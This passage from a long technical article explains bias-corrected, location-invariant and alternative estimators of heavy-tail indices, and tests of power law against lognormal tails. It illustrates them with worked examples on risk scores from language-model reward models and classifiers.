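The regression can still reduce the total error in large samples because it allows a larger k. Feuerverger and Hall prove that the remaining bias is an order of magnitude smaller, so k can grow faster with the sample size.

A sample of 2,000 may be too small for bias correction to help. For the Burr distribution with ρ = −1/4, a least-squares fit of γ and b at k = 100, with ρ known, has a standard error of at least 50%. It also has a bias of about −26%, because the trend is steeper than the model allows. The uncorrected Hill estimate at k = 27 has a smaller total error, with a bias of 38% and a standard error of about 19%.

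One compromise is to fit b but shrink it towards zero. *Ridge regression estimators for the extreme value index* (2018) does this with a penalty based on the bias vanishing as k decreases. The shrinkage reduces the variance but leaves part of the bias in the estimate.

### A correction that leaves the variance unchanged

Caeiro, Gomes and Pestana (2005), in *Direct Reduction of Bias of the Classical Hill Estimator*, avoid the extra variance by estimating the trend from many more observations than they use for γ. In the Hall–Welsh class A(t) = γβ·t^ρ, so the leading bias is a fraction β·(n/k)^ρ/(1 − ρ) of γ. Their estimator subtracts an estimate of this fraction:

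corrected H(k) = H(k) · ( 1 − β̂·(n/k)^ρ̂ / (1 − ρ̂) ).

For 2,000 Fréchet scores and k = 317, the true values β = 1/2 and ρ = −1 give a factor of 0.96. The average Hill estimate is about 1.04 times γ, so multiplying it by this factor gives almost exactly γ.

They calculate β̂ and ρ̂ from the largest k1 observations, where k1 is much larger than k. The error this adds to the estimate is approximately the original bias multiplied by

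(β̂ − β)/β + (ρ̂ − ρ)·log(n/k).

At a sensible k, the original bias is about as large as the standard error. If β̂ and ρ̂ are accurate enough to bring this expression close to zero, the correction adds an error that is small compared with the standard error, and the large-sample variance of √k times the estimation error stays at γ². If b is instead fitted from the same k spacings, its error is as large as the noise in H(k).

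The correction can remove most of the bias if β and ρ are right. For the Burr distribution with ρ = −1/4 and n = 2,000, correcting with the true values reduces the bias at k = 100 from 63% to about 1%, with a standard error of about 10%. But using the right β and assuming ρ = −1 would subtract only 2.5% of the estimate and leave a bias of 59%.

### How ρ and β are estimated

The usual estimator of ρ, which Fraga Alves and colleagues proposed in 2003, compares three estimates of γ:

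- g₁, the average log ratio, which is the Hill estimate;
- g₂, the square root of half the average squared log ratio;
- g₃, the cube root of one sixth of the average cubed log ratio.

All three estimate γ under a power law, since the mean square of an exponential variable is 2γ² and the mean cube is 6γ³. When the power law is only approximate, their biases differ. The ratio

T = ( log g₁ − log g₂ ) / ( log g₂ − log g₃ )

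no longer depends on γ or β in large samples, because both cancel, and it approaches 3(1 − ρ)/(3 − ρ). This limit is 1.5 for ρ = −1 and about 1.15 for ρ = −1/4. Solving for ρ gives

ρ̂ = −| 3(T − 1)/(T − 3) |.

A second version uses g₁, g₂ and g₃ without the logarithms. Caeiro and colleagues (2008) recommend the logarithmic version for ρ between −1 and 0 and the second for ρ below −1. Because ρ is unknown, they advise plotting both versions against k and choosing the one that is more stable at large k. They consider the choice of version more important than the exact value of k1.

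The estimator of β measures the trend in the first k1 scaled spacings. Its numerator compares their plain average with an average that gives more weight to the spacings near the threshold. If there is no trend, the two averages differ only by noise, and β̂ is close to zero.

### Reliance on the bulk of the sample

Caeiro and colleagues (2005) set k1 to the smaller of n − 1 and 2·n^0.995/log log n. For n = 2,000 this gives 1,898 observations, or 95% of the sample. The theory requires k1/n to go to zero, and under this formula it does, but so slowly that k1 would still be about 12% of n for a sample of 10^100 observations.

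So most of the information about the bias comes from ordinary scores, and a developer who kept only the top 50 of 2,000 scores can't calculate β̂ and ρ̂ this way. The 2008 paper recommends its corrected estimators over Hill's even to users who have only a few top observations, but those users would have to get β and ρ from somewhere else.

The correction also assumes that the departure from a power law in the bulk continues into the tail. Suppose the top 5% of scores follow an exact power law, while the rest look like the body of a Burr distribution with ρ = −1/4. The Hill estimate at k = 100 is then unbiased. If β̂ and ρ̂ match the Burr distribution, the correction lowers the estimate by 38% and makes the tail look much too light. Risk scores could plausibly follow this pattern if most outputs are harmless and the worst ones come from a separate kind of failure.

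Even without a break, having to estimate β and ρ can make the correction less accurate. In the 2008 paper's simulations with 1,000 observations, the corrected estimates for some distributions still differed clearly from those computed with the true β and ρ.

The paper applies a bias correction to 748 daily rises in the euro against the dollar. With ρ̂ = −0.69, the corrected Hill estimate rounds to 0.3 for every k from 68 to 333, while the ordinary estimate does so only from k = 43 to 168. The longer stable range makes k easier to choose, though it doesn't prove that the estimate is right.

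Neves and Xu (2025), in *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima*, propose a way to avoid estimating β and ρ so deep in the sample. They divide the data into blocks, take the maximum of each and apply the Hill estimator to the largest maxima. For these maxima, the second-order parameter is −1 whenever the original ρ is −1 or lower, so for many distributions it doesn't have to be estimated. Slowly converging tails, with ρ between −1 and 0, keep their original ρ. The simulations of the bias-corrected version use 5,000 observations in blocks of 20, which leaves 250 maxima, so they provide little evidence about small samples. With 2,000 outputs, the same block size would leave 100 maxima, and the method would use only the largest ones.

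### A comparison from 2026

In October 2026, Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues compared the corrected Hill estimator with several more flexible classes. These replace the average log ratio with another kind of mean:

- **Power means** average the p-th powers of the log ratios, divide by the value expected when γ = 1, and take the p-th root.
- **Lehmer means** divide the average p-th power by p times the average (p − 1)-th power.

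Both estimators reduce to the Hill estimator when p = 1, and each has its own bias correction. The paper's new versions also make the correction nonlinear. They multiply the estimate by 2 − e^x instead of 1 − x, where x is the estimated bias as a fraction of γ. For x = 0.3, the factor is 0.65 instead of 0.70, so the nonlinear version corrects a positive bias more strongly. It needs no extra parameters and has the same large-sample variance.

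The Fréchet simulations used earlier to check the formula for the best k come from this study. It covered four distributions and seven sample sizes from 50 to 5,000, and evaluated each estimator at its own best k. The table shows some of the root mean squared errors as percentages of γ. "Best other" is the most accurate of the power-mean and Lehmer-mean versions.

| Distribution | Hill, n = 100 | Corrected Hill, n = 100 | Best other, n = 100 | Hill, n = 1,000 | Corrected Hill, n = 1,000 | Best other, n = 1,000 |
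|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet, γ = 0.5 | 21% | 21% | 20% | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Burr, γ = 1, ρ = −0.8 | 32% | 20% | 19% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| Generalized Pareto, γ = 1 | 27% | 19% | 18% | 11% | 8% | 7% |
| Absolute Student t, 2 degrees of freedom | 30% | 18% | 17% | 13% | 5% | 5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the simple correction, and the choice of mean adds only a little. At n = 50, the smallest sample size, the corrected Hill estimator's error was 12% to 32% lower than the ordinary estimator's, but it was still 24% to 29% of γ.

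Linear corrections usually did best for the Fréchet and generalized Pareto distributions, while nonlinear ones did best for the Burr and Student t distributions, especially in larger samples. The paper says that every general class beat the Hill estimator on all four distributions, but its results contain exceptions. For Fréchet samples of 100, all six nonlinear versions had errors 5% to 10% larger than the Hill estimator's.

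Two features of the study's design make the results look better than a developer should expect. Every estimator used its best k, which is unknown in practice. All four distributions also have ρ equal to −0.8 or −1, so the study doesn't include any slowly converging tails, where errors in β and ρ matter most.

The study also applied ten estimators to 5,844 daily flows of the Whiteadder river in Britain, choosing k by an automatic search for a range over which the estimate was stable. The Hill estimate was 0.55 at k = 942. The nine corrected estimates ranged from 0.475 to 0.565, with k between 1,329 and 5,101. Their standard errors were 0.009 to 0.020, so the choice of correction could change the estimate by several standard errors.

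## Why does adding a constant to every score change the answer?

The Hill estimator and its bias-corrected versions use ratios of scores, which stay the same when every score is multiplied by the same factor but change when a constant is added to every score. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* lists this sensitivity to an added constant among the drawbacks that its new estimator shares with Hill's.

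The scores 40, 22, 15, 11 and 9 over a threshold of 8 gave H(5) = 0.74. Adding 10 to each turns them into 50, 32, 25, 21 and 19 over a threshold of 18, and H(5) drops to 0.43.

| Constant added | Largest ratio | H(5) | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 11.67 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.74 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 0.43 | 2.34 |
| 100 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 10.4 |

The estimate in the first row implies an infinite mean and the estimate in the third implies a finite variance, although the gaps between the scores are the same in every row. As the constant rises from just above −8, H(5) falls smoothly from arbitrarily large values towards zero, so an analyst could get any positive estimate by choosing the constant.

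### Why γ itself doesn't change

If P(X > x) behaves like x^(−α), then

P(X + c > x) ≈ (x − c)^(−α) = x^(−α)·(1 − c/x)^(−α).

The last factor approaches 1 as x grows, so the shifted scores have the same α and γ. The estimate changes because c/x is not small at the thresholds a real sample reaches.

The second-order condition shows how long the effect lasts. A shift turns the tail quantile function U(t) into U(t) + c. For a Pareto distribution with U(t) = t^γ, this is

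t^γ·(1 + c·t^(−γ)),

which belongs to the Hall–Welsh class with ρ = −γ. Araújo Santos, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2006), in *Peaks Over Random Threshold Methodology for Tail Index and High Quantile Estimation*, prove the general version. The shift adds −γc/U(t) to A(t), and this term shrinks at the rate t^(−γ). If the original ρ was below −γ, the new one is −γ. If it was above −γ, it stays the same, because the original departure from a power law was already the slower one to disappear. When the shift term dominates, the usual bias formula gives

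mean of H(k) ≈ γ − γc / ( (1 + γ)·U(n/k) ).

Adding a positive constant makes the tail look too light. Raising the threshold reduces this error most slowly for moderately heavy tails. Moving the threshold from the top 2.5% of scores to the top 0.25% removes about 68% of the shift term when γ = 0.5, but only 21% when γ = 0.1.

A shift can also remove bias if the original ρ equals −γ, because the two terms can then cancel. The Burr distribution with γ = 1/4 and ρ = −1/4, which needed k = 27 and still gave a poor estimate, has the tail (1 + x)^(−4). Adding 1 to every score makes it an exact Pareto distribution. The Hill estimator could then use nearly all 2,000 scores, with a standard error of about 2%, but the developer would have to know to add 1.

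### A Pareto distribution shifted by 5

Take a Pareto distribution with γ = 0.5 and minimum 1, and add 5 to every score. The top 2.5% of the original scores lie above √40, or 6.32, so the new threshold is 11.32. With a = 5/6.32 = 0.79, the mean log ratio above it is

1/a − log(1 + a)/a² ≈ 0.33.

The approximate bias formula gives 0.24 here, because it assumes that the shift is small compared with the threshold. The exact values for other thresholds are:

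| Share of scores above the threshold | Number out of 2,000 | Expected Hill estimate (true γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 500 | 0.20 |
| 2.5% | 50 | 0.33 |
| 0.25% | 5 | 0.43 |
| 0.025% | 0.5 | 0.475 |

With k = 50, a typical estimate of 0.33 has a textbook standard error of 0.05, so the true value of 0.5 lies more than three standard errors away. The estimated exponent is 3 instead of 2, which wrongly implies a finite variance.

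The corrected Hill estimator can fix this in principle, since a shift is another departure from a power law. Inserting the true second-order values, ρ = −1/2 and β = −5, raises the estimate from 0.33 to 0.51. In practice, the developer has to estimate both values from the bulk of the sample.

### Scores without a natural zero

Money and file sizes have an obvious zero, but many risk scores don't. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, note that the reference point is often arbitrary in applications, and the usual outputs of language-model pipelines are good examples:

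- A reward model, which rates answers, typically learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 5 to every rating fits the data equally well.
- A classifier's logit is the logarithm of the odds that an output is harmful. Changing the proportion of harmful examples in the training data shifts an ideal classifier's logits by a constant.
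- The negative log-likelihood of a continuous measurement rises by log 100 when the unit changes from metres to centimetres. For a piece of text, zero does have a meaning, namely a probability of 1, but nothing guarantees that the tail is closest to a power law when measured from there.

Reward-model outputs and logits can also be negative. If the threshold is negative and the top scores are positive, the ratios are negative and have no real logarithm. If the threshold and top scores are all negative, the formula returns a meaningless number, such as −1.04 for scores of −1 and −2 over a threshold of −4. Adding a constant that makes every score positive avoids both problems, but the estimate then depends on that constant.

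### Subtracting a quantile first

Araújo Santos and colleagues subtract a quantile of the sample before applying Hill's formula. They call the approach PORT, for "peaks over random threshold". With Q as the value below which a fraction q of the sample lies, the PORT-Hill estimator is

H_q(k) = (1/k) · Σ log( (X(i) − Q) / (X(k+1) − Q) ), summed over i = 1 to k.

A shift moves Q by the same amount as the scores, so subtracting Q cancels it. The large-sample variance stays at γ²/k, because the sample determines a central quantile much more precisely than it determines the tail. However, this method requires choosing q, which affects the bias. In the Pareto example at the top 2.5%, the expected estimate is 0.56 after subtracting the minimum, 0.59 after subtracting the median and 0.77 after subtracting the 90th percentile. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these values, but they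 are all too high, whereas the ordinary Hill estimator would be unbiased on the original, unshifted scores.

Setting q = 0 subtracts the sample minimum. Araújo Santos and colleagues warn that this is safe only if the distribution has a finite lower limit. Otherwise the minimum keeps falling as the sample grows, the estimator is inconsistent, and its plot can be flat at a value far from the truth. Logits have no lower limit, so subtracting the median or lower quartile is better.

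Gomes, Henriques-Rodrigues and Manjunath, in *Mean-of-order-p Location-Invariant Extreme Value Index Estimation*, tested the method on Student t samples, which include negative values. They used q = 0.25 and evaluated each estimator at its own best k. The errors below are root mean squared errors as percentages of γ.

| Distribution | n | Hill | Corrected Hill | PORT-Hill | PORT with bias correction |
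|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student t, 2 degrees of freedom | 100 | 41% | 41% | 22% | 16% |
| Student t, 2 degrees of freedom | 2,000 | 13% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 100 | 73% | 51% | 45% | 30% |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 2,000 | 28% | 22% | 14% | 9% |

These gains arise partly because two biases happen to cancel. The lower quartile of the first distribution is −0.82, so subtracting it adds 0.82 to every score. This produces a negative bias, which offsets the Hill estimator's positive bias for this distribution. With another q or another distribution, the two biases could add together instead.

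PORT can improve the estimate even when all the observations are positive, although Gomes and colleagues say it gains nothing in that case. In the Pareto example shifted by 5, every score is above 6, and PORT-Hill is still much closer to 0.5 than the ordinary estimator.

A developer who kept only the top 50 scores can't calculate Q, but recording the median as well would be enough.

### Using one of the top scores as the zero

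An older estimator needs only the upper order statistics. Li, Peng and Nadarajah (2008), in *A class of unbiased location invariant Hill-type estimators for heavy tailed distributions*, give the formula that Fraga Alves proposed in 2001:

F(k₀, k) = (1/k₀) · Σ log( (X(i) − X(k+1)) / (X(k₀+1) − X(k+1)) ), summed over i = 1 to k₀.

This is the PORT-Hill formula applied to the top k₀ scores, with X(k+1) in place of Q. The theory requires k₀ to be much smaller than k. The variance is about γ²/k₀, and Yu and colleagues give the leading bias from the subtraction as

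γ/(1 + γ) · (k₀/k)^γ.

So only k₀ of the k scores that the developer is willing to treat as the tail reduce the noise. With γ = 0.5, k = 50 and k₀ = 10, the standard error is about 0.16, and the average estimate for Pareto data is 0.73. Lowering k₀ to 5 brings the average down to 0.64 but raises the standard error to 0.22. To make the bias negligible, Yu and colleagues let k₀ grow more slowly than k^(2γ/(2γ+1)). For γ = 0.5, this power is √k, or about 7 when k = 50.

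Li and colleagues remove the leading bias by combining two averages of powers of these log ratios. Write M(p) for the average p-th power and Γ for the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Their estimator is

Γ(a)/M(a − 1) · √( M(2a)/Γ(2a + 1) ).

The leading bias vanishes for one value of a, which is 1.90 when γ = 1 and 2.37 when γ = 0.5. The right setting therefore depends on γ, the number the developer wants to estimate. High powers also give a few top scores most of the weight. According to the variance formula, the standard error is about 3.3 times that of the Fraga Alves estimator for γ = 1, and about 6 times for γ = 0.5.

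Li and colleagues' simulations with Fréchet data and γ = 1 show the trade-off between coverage and interval length. With 2,000 observations, nominal 95% intervals contained γ 73% of the time with the older estimator and 96% with the new one, but their average length rose from 0.24 to 0.82. With 200 observations, the new estimator's coverage was 99%, but its intervals had an average length of 6.4, which is too wide to be of much use for estimating a γ of 1.

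### Estimating the shift

Aban and Meerschaert (2001), in *Shifted Hill's Estimator for Heavy Tails*, treat the shift as an unknown parameter s. They assume P(X > x) = C·(x − s)^(−α) in the tail and estimate all three constants by maximum likelihood. The estimate of γ is Hill's formula applied to X(i) − s, and the best s lies below X(k+1) and satisfies

α/(X(k+1) − s) = (α + 1) · (1/k) · Σ 1/(X(i) − s), summed over i = 1 to k.

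The method adds no tuning setting besides k, but it increases the variance. Under the model, the excess over a threshold u is larger than y with probability (1 + y/(u − s))^(−α), which is a generalized Pareto distribution with positive shape γ. Estimating s is therefore equivalent to fitting that distribution, and the resulting estimate has nine times Hill's variance when γ = 0.5. Beirlant, Joossens and Segers (2009), in *Second-Order Refined Peaks-Over-Threshold Modelling for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, report that the leading bias of this fit contains the factor γ + ρ, so the fit removes the bias from a shift, where ρ = −γ, but not from other departures.

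Aban and Meerschaert tested their shifted estimator on 1,000 samples of 20,000 values from the symmetric stable distribution with α = 1.8, which gave Weron's false plateau. The true γ is 0.556. With k = 500, the Hill estimates averaged 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.019, and the shifted estimates averaged 0.592 with a standard deviation of 0.068. The shifted estimator's lower bias outweighed its extra noise in this case. With k = 25, the noise would be several times larger. For stable distributions with a smaller α, they found the ordinary Hill estimator better. The fitted shift s was about 1.5 even though the distribution is symmetric around zero, so s describes the part of the tail in use, not the centre of the data.

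The equation for s can also have no solution when k is very small. This happens with the five scores 40, 22, 15, 11 and 9 above a threshold of 8. The likelihood keeps rising as s goes to minus infinity, and the fitted tail approaches an exponential distribution, with γ falling to zero. These data gave a Hill estimate of 0.74, but they are no evidence of a power law when the shift is estimated too. For γ = 0.5 and k = 25, a normal approximation suggests that the equation would have no solution in roughly 5% of samples.

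Rácz, Kertész and Eisler (2009), in *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator*, choose the shift for each k by making the tail as straight as possible on a log-log plot, and then select k by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. They also suggest checking the size of α̂·ŝ/X(1), where ŝ is the estimated shift. If this ratio isn't small, the shift still matters even at the largest observation, and the fitted exponent describes a part of the tail beyond the data. About 10% of the 1,000 stocks they analysed had a ratio of 0.1 or more. For 2,000 scores from the shifted Pareto example, it would typically be about 0.2.

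The next table compares the methods for 2,000 Pareto scores with γ = 0.5 and an unknown shift. The standard errors are large-sample values.

| Method | Data needed | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORT-Hill, k = 50, median subtracted | Top 51 scores and the median | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Fraga Alves, k₀ = 10, k = 50 | Top 51 scores | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Fraga Alves, k₀ = 50, k = 500 | Top 501 scores | 0.64 | 0.07 |
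| Shifted-Pareto likelihood, k = 50 | Top 51 scores | about 0.5 | 0.21 |

PORT-Hill has the smallest total error here because the median of a Pareto distribution happens to be close to the distribution's natural zero. If the worst scores come from a separate kind of failure, the median may be a poor reference point, and the likelihood method is then safer even though its estimates are noisy.

### Nonlinear transforms

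Adding a constant to every score changes the estimate but not γ, whereas a nonlinear transform can change both. Squaring positive scores doubles every log ratio, so it doubles both H(k) and the true γ. Taking logarithms of a power-law score gives an exponential-type tail, and squeezing scores into the range from 0 to 1 removes the power law. Shift-invariant estimators can't undo these changes, and they shouldn't, because the transformed scores have a different tail.

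If the scores are exponentiated first, adding a constant to them no longer changes the Hill estimate, but rescaling them now does. Since e^(X + c) = e^c·e^X, a constant added to X becomes a factor and cancels. Hill's formula applied to e^X is the average of X(i) − X(k+1), which depends on the unit of X. For example, converting a negative log-likelihood from natural logarithms to bits multiplies it by 1.44 and raises the estimate by 44%.

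## What does the estimator report when the tail is not a power law?

The Hill estimate is always positive, so it can't match the true tail index when that index is zero, as for an exponential-type tail, or negative, as for a bounded one. In these cases, its value depends on the distribution and the threshold.

### The mean excess of the log scores

In a large sample the threshold X(k+1) is close to u = U(n/k), so H(k) is close to the mean excess of log X above log u:

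e(u) = mean of (log X − log u) among scores above u.

Bee, Riccaboni and Schiavo (2011), in *Pareto versus lognormal*, describe the Hill estimator in the same way. The mean excess also equals an integral of the tail probability:

e(u) = (1/P(X > u)) · ∫ P(X > x)/x dx, from u to infinity.

For a Pareto distribution, the integral equals γ at every threshold. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the top 2.5% of scores starts at u = log 40, or 3.69, and the integral equals 0.22.

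The logarithm of a lognormal score is normal, with some standard deviation σ. Its mean excess over the threshold, which is what the Hill estimator measures, is σ·(φ(z)/p − z), where p is the share of scores above the threshold, z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, and φ is the standard normal density. For p = 2.5%, z is 1.96 and φ(z) is 0.0584, so the mean excess is 0.38σ. A lognormal with σ = 2 would give an estimate of about 0.76 at that threshold, which implies an infinite variance, although every moment of a lognormal is finite.

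| Share above the threshold | Uniform on 0 to 1 | Exponential | Lognormal, σ = 1 | Pareto, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.054 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 2.5% | 0.013 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The first three columns all approach zero, but at very different speeds. The uniform estimate shrinks in proportion to p. The lognormal estimate shrinks roughly like σ/√(2·log(n/k)), and for σ = 1 it is still about 0.2 at the one-in-a-million level.

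The exponential belongs to a family that Beirlant and colleagues call Weibull-type, in which −log P(X > x) grows like x^(1/τ), up to a slowly varying factor. For these tails, H(k) is roughly τ/log(n/k) in the far tail, where τ is 1 for the exponential and 1/2 for the normal. For the top 2.5% of a standard normal sample, H(k) is about 0.17.

### Why the drift is hard to see

A power law should give a level Hill plot, so the lognormal's drift could in principle show that the tail is not a power law. In a sample of 2,000, noise mostly hides the drift. At k = 20 the average lognormal estimate is 0.34, with a textbook standard error of 0.08. Reducing k from 50 to 20 changes the average by only 0.04. Reducing it from 200 to 20 changes the average by 0.13, which is still less than two standard errors of the difference. Reducing k by another factor of ten would leave only two scores for the estimate.

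Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, explain the resemblance by rewriting the lognormal density as a power of x whose exponent changes slowly. If μ is the mean of log X, the apparent tail exponent is

α(x) = (log x − 2μ)/(2σ²).

When x grows by a factor λ, this rises by log λ/(2σ²). For σ = 3.4, it rises by only 0.3 when x grows by a factor of 1,000. For σ = 1.25, the value they give for US city sizes, it rises by about 1.5 when x grows by a factor of 100, which a large sample can detect.

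Distributions without power-law tails can be hard to tell apart by eye on a Hill plot. In Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Various Hill Plots*, which plots the exponent instead of γ, simulated samples from the normal, exponential, logistic and lognormal distributions all produce curves of much the same shape.

In *Strong, Weak and False Inverse Power Laws*, Perline (2005) calls a lognormal-like distribution a "false" power law when its largest observations resemble a Pareto. One of his examples is the capacity of steel plants in the United States and Canada in 1954. Two earlier publications had used the ten largest plants to illustrate a power law. When Perline added the other 75, the power law no longer fitted, but a lognormal fitted nearly the whole list.

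Collecting more data can make a lognormal tail look more like a power law if k stays the same. Bee and colleagues cite Perline's finding that the top 100 values of a lognormal sample look clearly Pareto when the sample has 100,000 values, but not when it has 1,000. In the larger sample, the top 100 values lie much further into the tail, where the apparent exponent changes less from one value to the next.

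### A score that cannot exceed 1

A classifier usually calculates a probability by applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to a logit z. Suppose the logits of 2,000 outputs are normal with mean −6 and standard deviation 1.5. The median probability is 0.0025, and the top 2.5% start at 0.045.

The expected Hill estimate at k = 50 is about 0.52, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.9. A power law with that exponent has infinite variance, but the score lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is finite. The next table extends the fitted power law beyond the threshold, using the expected estimate to exclude sampling noise.

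| Level | Score under the fitted power law | True score |
|---|---|---|
| One in 200 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| One in 2,000 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| One in 20,000 | 1.14 | 0.46 |
| One in a million | 8.8 | 0.76 |

The fit is good at one in 200, where the sample has data. The predicted probability passes 1, the highest possible value, at about one in 15,000, and is near 9 at one in a million.

Low sigmoid scores are nearly lognormal because 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is almost equal to e^z when the logit z is well below zero. At a score of 0.045 the two differ by less than 5%. The logarithm of the score is then nearly z, which is normal here with σ = 1.5. The Hill estimate for an exact lognormal would be 0.38 × 1.5, or 0.57, and the slight flattening of the sigmoid lowers it to 0.52.

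Saturation has the opposite effect. When the logit rises by a small amount, the log score rises by that amount times (1 − score), so the log score hardly changes when the score is near 1. If the mean logit is 0 instead of −6, with the same standard deviation, the top 2.5% of scores start at 0.95 and the expected Hill estimate is 0.019, about 1/27 of its value at −6. Even this estimate is too large for extrapolation, because it puts the one-in-a-million score at 1.15, above the maximum possible score of 1.

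The Hill estimator can still recover the exponent of a power law that stops at a maximum. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) calls the truncation soft when the maximum lies so far out that the sample would rarely reach it. In that case, the estimator remains consistent for the exponent below the maximum. The fitted power law then describes the observed range correctly and fails only near the maximum. A developer who knows the maximum is 1 can at least see where the fitted curve crosses it.

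### Estimators that allow zero or negative shape

Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan (1989), in *A moment estimator for the index of an extreme-value distribution*, extend the Hill estimator to all three kinds of tail. Let M₁ be H(k) and M₂ the average squared log ratio. Their estimate of the shape ξ is

M₁ + 1 − (1/2) / (1 − M₁²/M₂).

Under a power law, M₂ is close to 2M₁², so the last two terms cancel and leave M₁, the Hill estimate. When the tail is exponential-type or bounded, M₁ shrinks towards zero and those two terms give the zero or negative shape.

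The table compares the two estimators at the top 2.5%, again with expected values in place of a noisy sample.

| Distribution | Limiting shape ξ | Hill | Moment estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | −1 | 0.01 | −1.00 |
| Sigmoid, mean logit 0 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.65 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Sigmoid, mean logit −6 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pareto, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

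The moment estimator works well for the uniform and exponential distributions but is badly wrong for the lognormal and the low sigmoid scores. With k = 50, its standard error is about 0.15, so its expected estimate of 0.35 for the low sigmoid scores is more than two standard errors above zero. A developer could wrongly conclude that a bounded score has a heavy tail.

(The sigmoid scores have a limiting shape of zero despite their ceiling because the chance of coming within a small distance ε of 1 shrinks faster than any power of ε.)

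A generalized Pareto fit to the excesses has the same problem. For the low sigmoid scores, the shape that matches the distribution locally is about 0.42 at the threshold and turns negative only beyond about the one-in-15,000 score, which a sample of 2,000 usually doesn't reach. For an exponential-type tail, the fitted shape has a standard error of about 0.14 at k = 50 and 0.22 at k = 20, so small estimates of either sign are hard to distinguish from zero. These estimators can reveal a ceiling when scores pile up near it, but not when the worst observed scores are far below it.

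### Quantile plots

Two plots show the tail's shape directly. Both have log((k + 1)/i) on the horizontal axis, which is roughly where the i-th largest of k standard exponential variables should lie. An exponential quantile plot has X(i) on the vertical axis and is straight for an exponential tail. A Pareto quantile plot has log X(i) instead and is straight for a power law, with slope γ. A lognormal tail bends upwards in the exponential plot and downwards in the Pareto plot.

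With k = 50 out of 2,000, the bend in the Pareto plot is slight. For a lognormal with σ = 1, the slope falls from 0.43 at the threshold to 0.28 near the maximum. A straight line with the Hill slope misses the one-in-2,000 score by about 0.15 on the log scale, which is less than the random scatter of the largest score, about 0.34. The plots show gaps, repeated values and scores stuck at a ceiling more clearly than they show the bend.

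### Testing the power law against a lognormal

If X is Pareto above the threshold, the log ratios are exponential. If X is lognormal, they follow the upper part of a normal distribution. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 1 for an exponential and below 1 for the upper part of a normal.

Malevergne and colleagues base their test on this difference. They calculate the coefficient of variation of the log ratios, cap it at 1, and reject the power law if the result is too small. No other unbiased test (one at least as likely to reject the power law when it is false as when it is true) has more power against a lognormal tail.

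*Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (del Castillo, Daoudi and Lockhart, 2011) gives critical values for small samples. At the 5% level, the test rejects a power law only if the coefficient is below 0.791 for k = 50 or below 0.674 for k = 20. But for the top 2.5% of a lognormal, the coefficient's true value is 0.90, whatever σ is. By a rough calculation, the power is 10% to 20% for k = 50 and around 10% for k = 20, so the best available test would usually fail to reject a power law that is wrong.

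Comparing likelihoods has the same limit. In the top 2.5% of scores, the log-likelihood under the true lognormal is higher than under the best-fitting power law by an average of only 0.0057 per score. Over 50 scores this adds up to 0.28, which makes the data about 1.3 times as likely under the lognormal. For the expected total to reach 1.92, the usual 5% cutoff for one extra parameter, the developer would need about 340 scores above the same threshold, or 13,600 outputs.

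*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) recommends a likelihood comparison that allows "undecided" as a result. The method divides the difference in log-likelihood by an estimate of its random variation and favors one distribution only if the result is large enough. In simulations with a power law and a lognormal with σ = 2, using only the sign of the difference misclassified many moderate-sized samples. Allowing "undecided" cut the misclassifications to a few per thousand. For a few dozen scores, "undecided" is often the right answer. It still matters which distribution is correct, because two curves that agree on the data can give very different probabilities for rare events. For the lognormal with σ = 1, the power law fitted to the top 2.5% overestimates the one-in-a-million score by a factor of 2.8.

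### Other tests and their power

A general goodness-of-fit test checks whether the data are compatible with a power law, without specifying an alternative. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* does this by simulating many samples from the fitted model, refitting each one, and counting how often the simulated fit is worse than the real one. With 100 observations or fewer, the test on average did not rule out a power law for either the lognormal or the exponential samples in the paper's example.

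Del Castillo and colleagues instead take an exponential tail as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it is evidence for a heavier tail. Their tests use the excesses X − u rather than the log ratios. The next table gives the power of these and other tests at the 5% level. The ranges cover the different tests in each study.

| Null hypothesis | True distribution | Observations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
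| Exponential | Generalized Pareto, shape 0.25 | 50 | 31% to 42% |
| Exponential | Generalized Pareto, shape 0.5 | 50 | 65% to 80% |
| Exponential | Absolute Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 50 | 12% to 18% |
| Pareto | 1 + exponential | 20 | 24% to 51% |
| Pareto | 1 + lognormal, σ = 1 | 20 | 51% to 90% |
| Pareto | 1 + lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 20 | 6% to 24% |
| Pareto | Lognormal, σ = 2.5 | 50 | 19% |
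| Pareto | Lognormal, σ = 3 | 50 | 4% |

The rows with 20 observations come from *Revisiting the memoryless property* (Ndwandwe, Allison and colleagues, 2024), and the last two rows come from *A goodness of fit test for the Pareto distribution* (Taufer, Santi and colleagues, 2018). With σ = 3, the test by Taufer and colleagues had only 12% power even with 1,000 observations.

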